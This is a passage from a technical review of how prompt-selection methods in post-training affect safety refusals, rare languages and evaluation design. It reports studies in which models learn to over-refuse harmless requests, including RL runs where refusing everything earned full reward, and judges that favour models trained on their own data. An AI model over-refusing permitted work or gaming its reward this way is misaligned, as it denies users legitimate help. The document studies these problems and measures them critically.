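The size of the loss may be specific to models early in pretraining. The copies in the table branched off after only 49 billion tokens, and the web-text copy refused about 57% of harmful requests after DPO. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro started from a checkpoint with about four trillion tokens of pretraining, the corresponding model still refused about 85% after the same DPO stage. The advantage of the safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5, probably because 500 million tokens were now a tiny part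 of the model's training data. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) also found that refusals largely survived when models were trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine, although their searches became less safe under adversarial testing.

The timing of the safety text also matters. In another comparison, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. After DPO, refusal had fallen by an average of 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the copy trained on it first. The experiment concerns pretraining, but it suggests that safety data offers less protection when a lot of other material follows it.

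The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of an answer. A trained classifier agreed with this count on 97 to 99% of answers, so the count is reliable. But the same classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, possibly because a very small model can fail to give useful help with a harmful request even when it doesn't refuse. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish which prompts to refuse.

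### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse some harmless ones too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to answer more than 90% of harmful test prompts safely, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together during training. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary request about how hurricanes form also rose to around 10% for part of the run.

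They explain this with the same interaction between gradients that makes a model get worse at prompts it had mastered. Here they apply it to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. Using 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests, they estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. The effect was particularly strong between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and it stayed roughly constant during fine-tuning. The estimate doesn't show whether training on one prompt makes refusal of the other more or less likely, but the refusal rates for both kinds rose together, which indicates that they move in the same direction. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't tend, by itself, to teach the model to refuse one kind and answer the other.

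Their remedy adds a short stage before the safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes to train a middle layer of the model to represent the two sets differently, with the later layers frozen. Supervised fine-tuning then proceeds as before. They compared this with adding the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of 1,319 separate look-alikes that each model answered, then the share of harmful prompts to which it responded safely.

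| Model | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Look-alikes added | Separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The separation stage helped all three models with little or no loss of safety, which supports the explanation. But it lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and an AI judge preferred Llama's answers to those of the ordinary fine-tuned model only 46% of the time. Adding look-alikes to the training data helped only one of the three models on this test, so including some harmless prompts isn't always enough.

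### Harmless prompts have to match the harmful ones

When reinforcement learning uses only harmful prompts, a model can earn full reward by refusing everything. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that in early runs of this kind, the reward quickly stopped rising, the answers became short, and the model refused even harmless and ambiguous requests. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones further reduced unnecessary refusals while maintaining safety.

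Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied which harmless prompts do this. Harmful training prompts usually contain a lot of harmless wording. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model may learn to refuse other requests with those phrases. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts and keep the rest.

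Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses prompts refused 3.6% of these rewritten ones. After supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss. Refusals were less common for rewritten prompts that were less similar to the originals, falling to 45% for the loosest versions.

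Xue and colleagues then compared a general collection of about 22,000 harmless instructions with a set of 248 harmless prompts made from the rewritten ones. They used both sets in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table gives results for the same Llama model. A harmful request counts as answered if the response contains no refusal phrase.

| Training | Harmless data | Mathematics problems refused | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
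|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Supervised | General | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Supervised | Matched | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The 248 matched prompts prevented far more over-refusal than a general set roughly 90 times as large. They also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, especially in reinforcement learning, where it answered three times as many. A developer who cares most about refusing dangerous requests might reasonably decide not to use them.

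A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has had unusually harsh safety training, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as typical. Lu, Xu and colleagues also used general instructions as their harmless data, and their training did much less damage. The comparison between the two kinds of harmless data is more informative than the absolute rates. It may also explain why adding look-alikes helped so little in Lu, Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the look-alikes came from a separate collection and did not share wording with the harmful training prompts.

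A selector that scored prompts before training would have discarded most of the useful ones. If the sampled answers to the rewritten prompts had the same average refusal rate of 3.6%, a filter with eight rollouts would have kept at most 26% of those prompts, and fewer if the refusals were concentrated on a few of them. The prompts looked mastered only because safety training hadn't begun, and the model went on to refuse them 71 to 100% of the time.

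### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to reduce over-refusal by changing what the reward measures. Their model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They argue that safety-trained models often decide to refuse at once and use the reasoning only to justify the decision. They suggest that a model that considers what a harmful reading of the request would involve should be better at telling whether the request is harmful.

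For harmful prompts, they therefore use two opposing rewards. The model gets one for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning, up to a limit, and the other for giving a safe final answer. They keep harmless prompts in the same run and reward helpfulness on them, to stop the model from refusing everything.

Adding the two safety rewards together and applying the total to the whole response didn't work. Answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as the reward could measure, so the reward for harmful reasoning dominated the rest of training. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

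Kim and Kumar next tried a form of selection, skipping every rollout whose answer already had the maximum safety score. This reversed the problem. The remaining rollouts had answers that still needed to become safer, and in the starting model, unsafe answers tended to go with harmful reasoning. Training on these rollouts therefore made the reasoning less harmful too, although the reasoning reward was meant to do the opposite. The filter had removed rollouts that were still useful for training the reasoning, even though their answers could not be made any safer.

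The version that worked calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applies each only to its own part of the text. It still skips rollouts whose answer advantage is zero. Selection by signal can therefore work with two opposing goals, provided that training assigns credit for each separately.

The final model has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar score it by the quadratic mean of two rates, how often it withstands automated attacks on its safety training and how often it answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same setup with a reward for the answer alone and 0.910 with the two rewards added together. The quadratic mean is generous because it gives a model that refuses everything 0.71 out of 1. Each score also comes from a single model made by averaging the weights of four runs, so the scores don't measure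 variation between runs. The method looks promising for small reasoning models, but the evidence for its advantage is weak.

### The Beam safety mixture

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a developer selecting safety prompts by signal for a large model. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two teacher models from the same checkpoint, one for agentic work such as programming and one for alignment, which covers safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then distilled both into one model by training that model to match the teachers on answers it had written itself.

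Reflection first trained the alignment teacher with supervised fine-tuning, using data in which 1.6% of the examples were about safety. It built those examples in rounds, each time adding prompts where the latest model had complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge grading each response. For this stage it dropped the safety tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, to focus training on unsolved cases.

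Two fixed proportions limited the effect of this selection. Safety tasks kept a 5% weight in the overall mixture, however many the model had mastered, and Reflection used one harmless safety task for every five harmful ones. If the safety tasks had equal weight, the harmless ones made up about 0.8% of the mixture. A model that refused everything would pass 83% of the safety tasks.

Reflection measured the results on its own test of 1,500 human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial. Harmful refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or redirects to a safe goal. Harmless compliance is the share of harmless requests that it answers or asks to have clarified. The harmless requests all concern sensitive subjects, so they represent requests that resemble harmful ones rather than everyday requests.

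During reinforcement learning, harmful refusal rose by 8.3% and harmless compliance fell by 10.5%. During distillation, harmful refusal fell by 4.4% and harmless compliance rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. Reflection gives the final rates as 88.9% and 81.5%, from which we can estimate the rates for the earlier stages.

| Stage | Harmful refusal | Harmless compliance |
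|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The calculation assumes that all the figures come from the same version of the test and that each change is relative to the previous stage. If the changes during distillation are instead relative to the fine-tuned model, the estimates move by less than one point.

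On these estimates, reinforcement learning cut failures to refuse harmful requests from 14% to 7%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17% to 26%. Distillation then reversed most of the increase in harmless requests refused and more than half of the improvement on harmful ones. Over both stages, refusal of harmful requests rose by about three percentage points and compliance with harmless ones fell by one or two. Reflection saw the same pattern repeatedly across its training iterations, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of one run.

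It isn't clear how much of the over-refusal came from dropping mastered tasks, because five-sixths of the safety tasks rewarded refusal, which could have produced the same shift without any selection. Selection would have made the shift worse if many of the dropped tasks were look-alikes that the fine-tuned model answered well but the later model began to refuse. Model size also matters. In an earlier comparison with the same data and recipe, using a teacher with 501 billion parameters instead of 100 billion cut over-refusal by 48.7%, again in relative terms, and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

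The remaining over-refusal is mostly on requests that are permissible but call for some care. The released model complied with 70.8% of these in the test, compared with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, about the same as other open models. A developer who checked only ordinary traffic would have seen little sign of over-refusal.

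Reflection also offers a formula for how reinforcement learning changes a behaviour such as refusal. If the behaviour appears in a share π of rollouts, and its reward is g standard deviations higher than that of the alternatives, then its log-odds L change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. For a fixed g, the push on the behaviour is about 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%. If refusal alone decides the reward, g itself grows as 1/√(π(1 − π)), and the push shrinks more slowly, in line with the GRPO weight described earlier. A related formula for the reward predicted the gains in 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

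According to Reflection, a behaviour that the reward neither favours nor penalises stays at the level it had after supervised fine-tuning. The arithmetic experiments seem to contradict this, since refusal fell by up to 18 points even though the reward had nothing to do with it. This is probably because Reflection's formula only covers behaviour on the training prompts. It leaves out how training on one prompt changes behaviour on another, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests that a selector has removed.

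Reflection selected questions by signal to train a model to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and to abstain when it didn't. As with refusals, such training can overshoot, so the selection was designed to protect both behaviours. It discarded questions whose 16 sampled responses all earned the same reward, sorted the rest into five bands by average reward, and drew equally from each band. In the low-reward bands, it also required at least one abstention per question. During training, confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same.

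## How can one tell that a neglected group has got worse?

To find out whether a neglected group has got worse, a developer has to test it separately, with enough prompts to reveal a small decline, all set aside before selection began. An overall score can easily miss the decline. If safety prompts make up 4% of a test set and the model's score on them falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points (0.04 × 10). A gain of 0.42 points on the other 96% would offset that loss.

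A change of 0.4 points is also too small to notice on a test of 1,000 prompts with a score of about 80%, where the standard error is 1.3 points. Giving every group equal weight helps a little, but with ten groups, a 10-point fall in one still moves the average by only one point.

Gains and losses can cancel within a group too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after training, and counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. In models that had learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, they found large gains in mathematics and logic, but moderate forgetting of general knowledge and heavy forgetting of cultural knowledge.

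For multiple-choice tests, a correction subtracts the changes expected from guessing. With four options and a score that falls from 80% to 70%, the model would be expected to guess correctly at first and then answer wrongly on about 2% of all questions. The correction doesn't cover randomness in how the model writes its answers, which a second test of the starting model would reveal.

### Drawing the test prompts

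Before selecting any training prompts, the developer can divide the full pool into groups, such as prompts in one language or safety requests of one kind, and set aside a random sample from each. The developer then tests every checkpoint on these same prompts. Both the prompts and close copies of them have to stay out of training, or the test will partly measure memorization.

Testing on the selected prompts would be misleading. The mixed-outcome filter keeps only the safety prompts that the model has just mishandled at least once, so regression to the mean would tend to raise the model's score on a second test even without training. The test would also leave out most of the prompts at risk. In the worked example at the start, the filter kept 31 of the 400 safety prompts.

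The average for a broad stratum can hide a problem in one part of it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models gave harmful answers to toxic prompts. One of them, Airavata, did so for 4.2% of the toxic prompts in a hate-speech benchmark, but for 9.0% of those about mental disability. A developer who treated hate speech as a single stratum would miss the difference. Splitting the stratum would reveal it but leave fewer prompts in each group.

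### How many prompts each group needs

Suppose a model handles 98% of safety prompts acceptably before training and 96% afterwards. The score has barely moved, but the number of failures has doubled. A developer might reasonably want an 80% chance of detecting this fall, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If each model answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

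n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The middle term adds the variances of the two models' scores on a single prompt. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, or somewhat fewer here because the variance also shrinks.

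Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number, because a prompt that both models get wrong no longer adds noise to the comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the paired version of the formula. The middle term becomes b + c − (b − c)², where b is the share of prompts that only the old model gets right and c is the share that only the new model gets right. The table applies this to the fall from 98% to 96%.

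| How the failures overlap | Only the old model right (b) | Only the new model right (c) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 3.92% | 1.92% | about 1,140 |
| New model repeats half of the old failures | 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| New model repeats all of the old failures | 2% | 0% | about 385 |

If the two models' failures are independent, pairing doesn't lower the number of prompts per model, though the same set can be used for both. Across 40 comparisons between open models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. A model and a further-trained copy of it may share more of their failures than two unrelated models do, in which case pairing would save more prompts.

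McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If neither model is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all disagreements favour the same model is then 3.1% for six disagreements and 6.3% for five, so at least six are needed for a significant result at the 5% level when all of them favour the old model.

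Two common features of real tests push the number of prompts needed back up. One is that prompts are often related, and five rewordings of a request provide less information than five different requests. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, 432 questions would have been enough if they were independent. Adjusting for how the models' differences clustered by subject raised that number to 13,621.

The other is the number of groups. If a developer tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 brings that chance back down to about 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed per group from 1,140 to about 2,170.

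### Languages with few prompts

If a language makes up 0.1% of a 50,000-prompt pool, the developer has only 50 prompts for testing it, even if none are used for training. In the best case, where the new model fails every prompt the old one failed, 50 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score only if the fall is about 15 points or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this smallest detectable difference in advance to decide whether a test is worth running.

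Sampling more answers to each prompt helps show whether the model has got worse on those 50 prompts. Testing whether it has got worse in the language as a whole requires new prompts, preferably from people who speak it. Developers can also pool results from related languages, which would reveal a shared decline but might hide a decline in only one of them.

Another way to get more from a small test is to score smaller units. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) compares its Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B on finding the dictionary forms of words. It applies McNemar's test to individual words, which gives many more observations than whole sentences would. But words from the same sentence are related, so the test can overstate how certain the result is.

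The usual error bars are also unreliable for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are too narrow below a few hundred prompts and shrink to zero when a model gets every answer right. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 7%. For a language with few test prompts, a finding of "no significant decline" often means only that the test was too small to detect one.

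### Losses that knowledge tests miss

*CapTrack*, a March 2026 study from Thomson Reuters, shows how much a narrow set of tests can miss. It uses 28 benchmarks and sorts the abilities they measure into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes and how long its replies are.
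- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools and remembering commitments from earlier in a conversation.

The researchers trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general data. They report each score as a percentage change from the same model before training. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge exam, and by 0.7% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed this loss. Models whose average over all benchmarks barely changed often had substantial losses in particular groups.

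*CapTrack* also compares DPO with instruction fine-tuning, a common form of supervised fine-tuning. In a version of the comparison that matched the amount of data, domain mix, learning rate and batch size, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after instruction fine-tuning and 2.71% after DPO. Using DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. The researchers attribute DPO's advantage mainly to the training method and its frozen copy of the model, but the two methods also used data in different forms.

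Scores fell only slightly on average after DPO, but some fell more. In the main legal experiments, multilingual robustness fell by around 9% under DPO, and the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. Multilingual prompts and unsafe requests are two of the groups that informativeness-driven selection tends to neglect. The study can't isolate the effect of selection, but it shows that preference training can harm performance on these groups while knowledge scores hold steady.

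Percentage changes can make a safety problem look small. If correct refusals fall from 98% to 96%, *CapTrack* would class the change of −2% as minor, although the model now fails twice as often. *CapTrack* includes only 200 harmful requests. Even in the best case for detection, where the new model repeats every old failure, McNemar's test on 200 prompts would have about a 21% chance of detecting that fall. One of *CapTrack*'s two multilingual benchmarks has 500 questions in ten languages, or about 50 per language. The full set may be large enough to reveal a large overall decline, but 50 questions are rarely enough to identify which language caused it.

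### Refusals need two rates

For safety prompts, the developer needs to report both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. A rise in refusals can mean that the model has got better at recognising harm or that it refuses more of everything. The developer can tell which only by checking whether the model also answers fewer harmless requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across their 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but individual cases show that a model can do badly or well on both measures. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.2%. These comparisons are between finished models, whereas during a single training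 run one rate often improves as the other gets worse, as happened with Beam.

The same problem affects agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) sorts each attempt at a task into safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion or over-refusal, with a fifth category for attempts cut short by a technical fault. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower unsafe completion rate than Llama-3.3-70B (4% compared with 7%), but it completed only 72% of the permitted tasks, while Llama completed 97%.

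The harmless requests must be ones the model might plausibly refuse. *CapTrack* uses school mathematics problems as its harmless requests, and a model could answer all of them while refusing every question about killing a Python process. Developers may neglect safety and rare languages at the same time, so they also need both rates for each language.

### Choosing who grades the answers

If an AI judge or reward model chose the training prompts or labelled the answers, it shouldn't be the only one to grade the result, because any mistake it makes consistently will affect both the training and the test. For example, the reward model that scored the unsafe answer higher in Bodo would count a shift towards that answer as an improvement.

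Judges can also favour models they helped to train. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes experiments in which one AI model wrote the data for supervised fine-tuning and then judged the results. In most of the model pairs tested, the judge strongly preferred the model trained on its own data.

A second judge from a different model family is a useful check, particularly on harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used one judge based on Llama and another based on Qwen. The two judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated across models (0.99), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36. One model's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. One of the researchers also read 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reports siding with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those figures can't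 both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so this check doesn't settle which judge to trust.

Sorting answers into clear categories also helps. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), two judges sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. The main finding held under both judges. A separate label for incoherent text would also have exposed the empty answers that a safety judge rewarded in the DPO experiments described earlier.

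*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on a judge's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge's agreement with human graders is high. Testing more prompts narrows the error bars but leaves the judge's bias in place, so a difference in how the judge treats two models can look like a real difference between them.

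Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same answers and use their grades to correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 97% of all answers, and on a sample of 100 it passes 97 while people pass 94. The simplest correction subtracts three points and gives 94%. If all three disagreements are failures the judge missed, the correction has a standard error of about 1.7 points, almost as large as the two-point fall the developer is looking for. A hundred human grades can therefore reveal a badly biased judge, but many more are needed to detect a small decline in safety.

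## How much should be reserved by quota or drawn at random?

A quota guarantees that a neglected group is included in training, while a random share gives every prompt some chance of being included. But under GRPO, adding more safety prompts that the model has already mastered adds no reward gradient. Quotas help more with preference data, where every labelled pair contributes something. Published shares range from 1% to 25%, and few developers report comparing their share with others.

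### Building the batch

A developer can combine both protections with selection by score:

1. Divide the pool into strata before scoring it, for example by language, field and safety category.
2. Set a minimum number of places for each stratum.
3. Draw a fixed fraction of the batch at random from the whole pool, ignoring the scores.
4. If a stratum is still below its minimum, add its highest-scoring remaining prompts.
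5. Fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring prompts from any stratum.

Clusters found by an algorithm can stand in for strata, but a small language may not get a cluster of its own.

Strata also overlap. A dangerous request in Bengali belongs to both the Bengali and safety strata, but a minimum for each doesn't guarantee that any such requests are selected. Setting a minimum for each combination would guarantee it, but twenty languages and ten safety categories make 200 combinations. A minimum of ten prompts each would take up half of a 4,000-prompt batch.

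### Dividing the places between groups

Suppose the developer wants a batch of 4,000 prompts from the earlier pool of 10,000. The mixed-outcome filter supplies almost exactly that number, including 31 safety prompts. The developer could instead set each stratum's share in one of three common ways.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the pool. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of places, as far as its supply of prompts allows. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more places to strata that are large or varied:

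n_h = n · N_h S_h / Σ_k N_k S_k.

Here n is the batch size, N_h is the number of prompts in stratum h, and S_h is the standard deviation, within that stratum, of the quantity the developer wants to average. The rule makes the estimated average for the whole pool as precise as possible. Adding one prompt from stratum h reduces the variance of that estimate by an amount roughly proportional to (N_h S_h/n_h)². The best split makes this reduction the same for every stratum, so n_h must be proportional to N_h S_h.

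If we measure whether an answer is acceptable, S_h is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.14 for the everyday and rare-language prompts, 0.50 for the hard ones and 0.10 for the safety ones.

| Group | In pool | Filter alone | Proportional | Equal | Neyman | Neyman with a 4% safety floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 6,000 | 895 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 1,364 | 1,331 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 2,977 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,435 | 2,376 |
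| Rare-language | 600 | 90 | 240 | 600 | 136 | 133 |
| Safety | 400 | 31 | 160 | 400 | 65 | 160 |

Neyman allocation gives the safety prompts 65 places, well under half of their proportional share. If the model handled them correctly 99.9% of the time, they would get 21. If every sampled answer were acceptable, the measured standard deviation would be zero and they would get none.

This is harmless in a survey, because the statistician multiplies each stratum's average by its share of the population, so a stratum with few samples keeps its full weight. In ordinary training, a stratum with fewer prompts has less influence on the model. A developer who borrows Neyman's rule therefore needs a floor, as in the last column, or weights that restore each stratum's share.

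Equal allocation uses every rare-language and safety prompt in the pool. If the developer repeats this for every batch, the model is trained on those prompts far more often than on the others and may memorise them.

### What a random share adds

Suppose the developer draws 20% of the batch, or 800 prompts, at random from the whole pool. About 32 of these will be safety prompts. The filter fills the other 3,200 places and adds about 25 more safety prompts, for a total of about 57. A 4% quota for safety prompts gives 160. The developer would have to draw the entire batch at random to get that many without a quota.

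Random draws protect groups that nobody thought to define. They give every prompt in the pool at least an 8% chance of selection in each batch, whatever its score. Over 36 independently drawn batches, the chance that a given prompt is never drawn at random falls to 5%. But a language with only ten prompts in the pool would still have no prompts drawn at random in 43% of batches.

Random draws also keep the scores up to date. A selector that relies on past results may still score a prompt as moderately difficult long after the model has mastered it. Okonkwo and colleagues saw this in two existing selectors, which drifted toward prompts with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8.

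Some selectors don't guarantee each prompt a minimum chance of being chosen. The selector in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which prompts will give mixed results and always takes the most likely ones. If it hasn't tried a prompt for a while, its prediction for that prompt drifts back toward uncertainty, so it tends to return to the prompt once better candidates run out. Mao, Qu and colleagues found that predictions for the 256 least-sampled prompts were only slightly less accurate than for randomly chosen ones, and suggest that many of these prompts are very easy or very hard. This suggests that few rollouts are wasted, but a slow decline on the very easy prompts could go unnoticed.

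Drawing some of the prompts at random can lower performance. In RLVR on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues got an average score of 48.6% with uniform sampling and 52.1% with their selector, using the same number of rollouts. If the loss grew in proportion to the random share, a 20% share would lower the score by about 0.7 points. This is only a rough estimate, because they didn't test mixtures.

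The disadvantage of drawing prompts at random may come mostly from prompts that are too hard. In RLVR experiments on mathematics, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that training on the easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set. The researchers defined hard problems by how rarely the starting model solved them in eight attempts. A developer could leave such problems out of the random draw, but in the worked example this would again remove most of the rare-language prompts.

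### Weighting prompts by their chance of selection

A developer who knows each prompt's chance of selection can undo the effect of the scores with inverse-probability weighting. If prompt x has a chance π(x) of entering the batch, the developer multiplies its gradient by 1/π(x). A prompt with an 8% chance gets a weight of 12.5, so on average it contributes as much as it would if every batch contained the whole pool. The weighting can't help a prompt whose chance is zero, which is one reason to draw some prompts at random.

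The weighting makes gradients noisier. Suppose every prompt in the example comes with a labelled preference pair. The 3,992 prompts that the score favours each have an 88% chance of selection and a weight of 1.13, and the other 6,008 each have an 8% chance and a weight of 12.5. About 480 heavily weighted pairs then represent 60% of the pool. By a standard approximation, the 4,000 weighted pairs give a gradient about as precise as 1,260 equally weighted pairs would.

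If gradients vary equally across prompts, a developer who wants the average over the pool would therefore do better to draw all 4,000 pairs at random. Weighting is better only when the low-scoring prompts have small gradients, so that a weight of 12.5 on one of them adds little noise. Capping the weights reduces the noise but moves the objective away from the pool's average again.

Weighting can also cancel a quota. If the developer gives safety prompts 10% of the batch and then weights every prompt by the inverse of its chance of being selected, the safety prompts go back to 4% of the objective, their share of the pool. The developer has to decide what proportions the objective should have. There is no special reason to restore the pool's proportions, which often reflect which prompts were easy to collect.

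### How a sampler changes what GRPO optimizes

With GRPO, the effect of weighting depends on when selection happens. Weighting has nothing to correct if the developer only discards groups after seeing that all their rollouts got the same reward, but a selector that predicts difficulty before the rollouts changes the objective.

Okonkwo and colleagues calculate that, with uniform sampling and large groups, GRPO increases the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, where p is the pass rate. With a sampler that favours prompts near some target pass rate, it instead increases something close to a count of the prompts whose pass rates exceed the target. Making a prompt more reliable once it is well above the target adds almost nothing to this total.

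Their own sampler's target pass rate settled at about 0.29 with eight rollouts per prompt. By their formula, raising a safety prompt's pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99 under uniform sampling adds about 1.4 times as much to the objective as raising one from 0.50 to 0.54. With a sampler centred on 0.29 and as wide as they recommend, it adds only about a sixth as much.

Drawing a share of the prompts at random restores some of the uniform objective, in proportion to the size of the share, and with it some of the reward for reliability. The formula describes what training rewards, but it treats each prompt's gradient as separate, so it leaves out the interference that makes performance on neglected prompts get worse.

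### A place in the batch doesn't guarantee a gradient

In the worked example, a safety prompt has a 7.7% chance of producing a mixed group in GRPO. If the developer fills a 160-place quota by drawing safety prompts at random, only about 12 will produce mixed groups.

The table compares four ways to build the batch. It assumes that the developer selects prompts and trains on them using the same rollouts.

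| Selection rule | Safety prompts | Safety prompts with mixed outcomes | All prompts with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 31 | 31 | 3,992 |
| 20% random, the rest filtered | 57 | 27 | 3,519 |
| 4% safety quota, drawn at random | 160 | 12 | 3,852 |
| 4% safety quota, mixed prompts first | 160 | 31 | 3,871 |

None of the three alternatives gives GRPO more safety prompts to learn from than the filter does. The filter had already kept every safety prompt with a gradient, so the model answered all the added prompts correctly eight times out of eight. To fill the quota with 160 mixed prompts, the developer would need either a pool of about 2,070 safety prompts or about five passes through the example's 400, with new rollouts each time. Either way, it would take about 16,600 rollouts, compared with 1,280 for 160 prompts drawn at random.

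A quota helps more when, for example, the developer filters the pool once, before training, and samples new rollouts later. Most of the 31 safety prompts that the filter kept had given mixed outcomes by chance, and only two or three would do so again. A random draw of 160 safety prompts would still give about 12 with mixed outcomes. Real safety prompts differ in difficulty, so the filter would keep some that are harder for the model, and the quota's advantage would be smaller.

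A quota also helps when the selector ranks prompts and takes only the highest-ranked. If the batch had 1,000 places and the selector ranked prompts with pass rates near 0.5 highest, hard prompts would fill every place, and the 31 mixed safety prompts would be left out unless a quota reserved places for them.

Unanimous groups also produce updates when a recipe penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes the updates from these groups as dominated by this penalty. Some recipes set the penalty to zero.

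Harder prompts can also make good use of the quota, as the unsolved tasks do in Reflection's 5% safety share, but they leave no room for the prompts the model has already mastered, which the quota might have protected.

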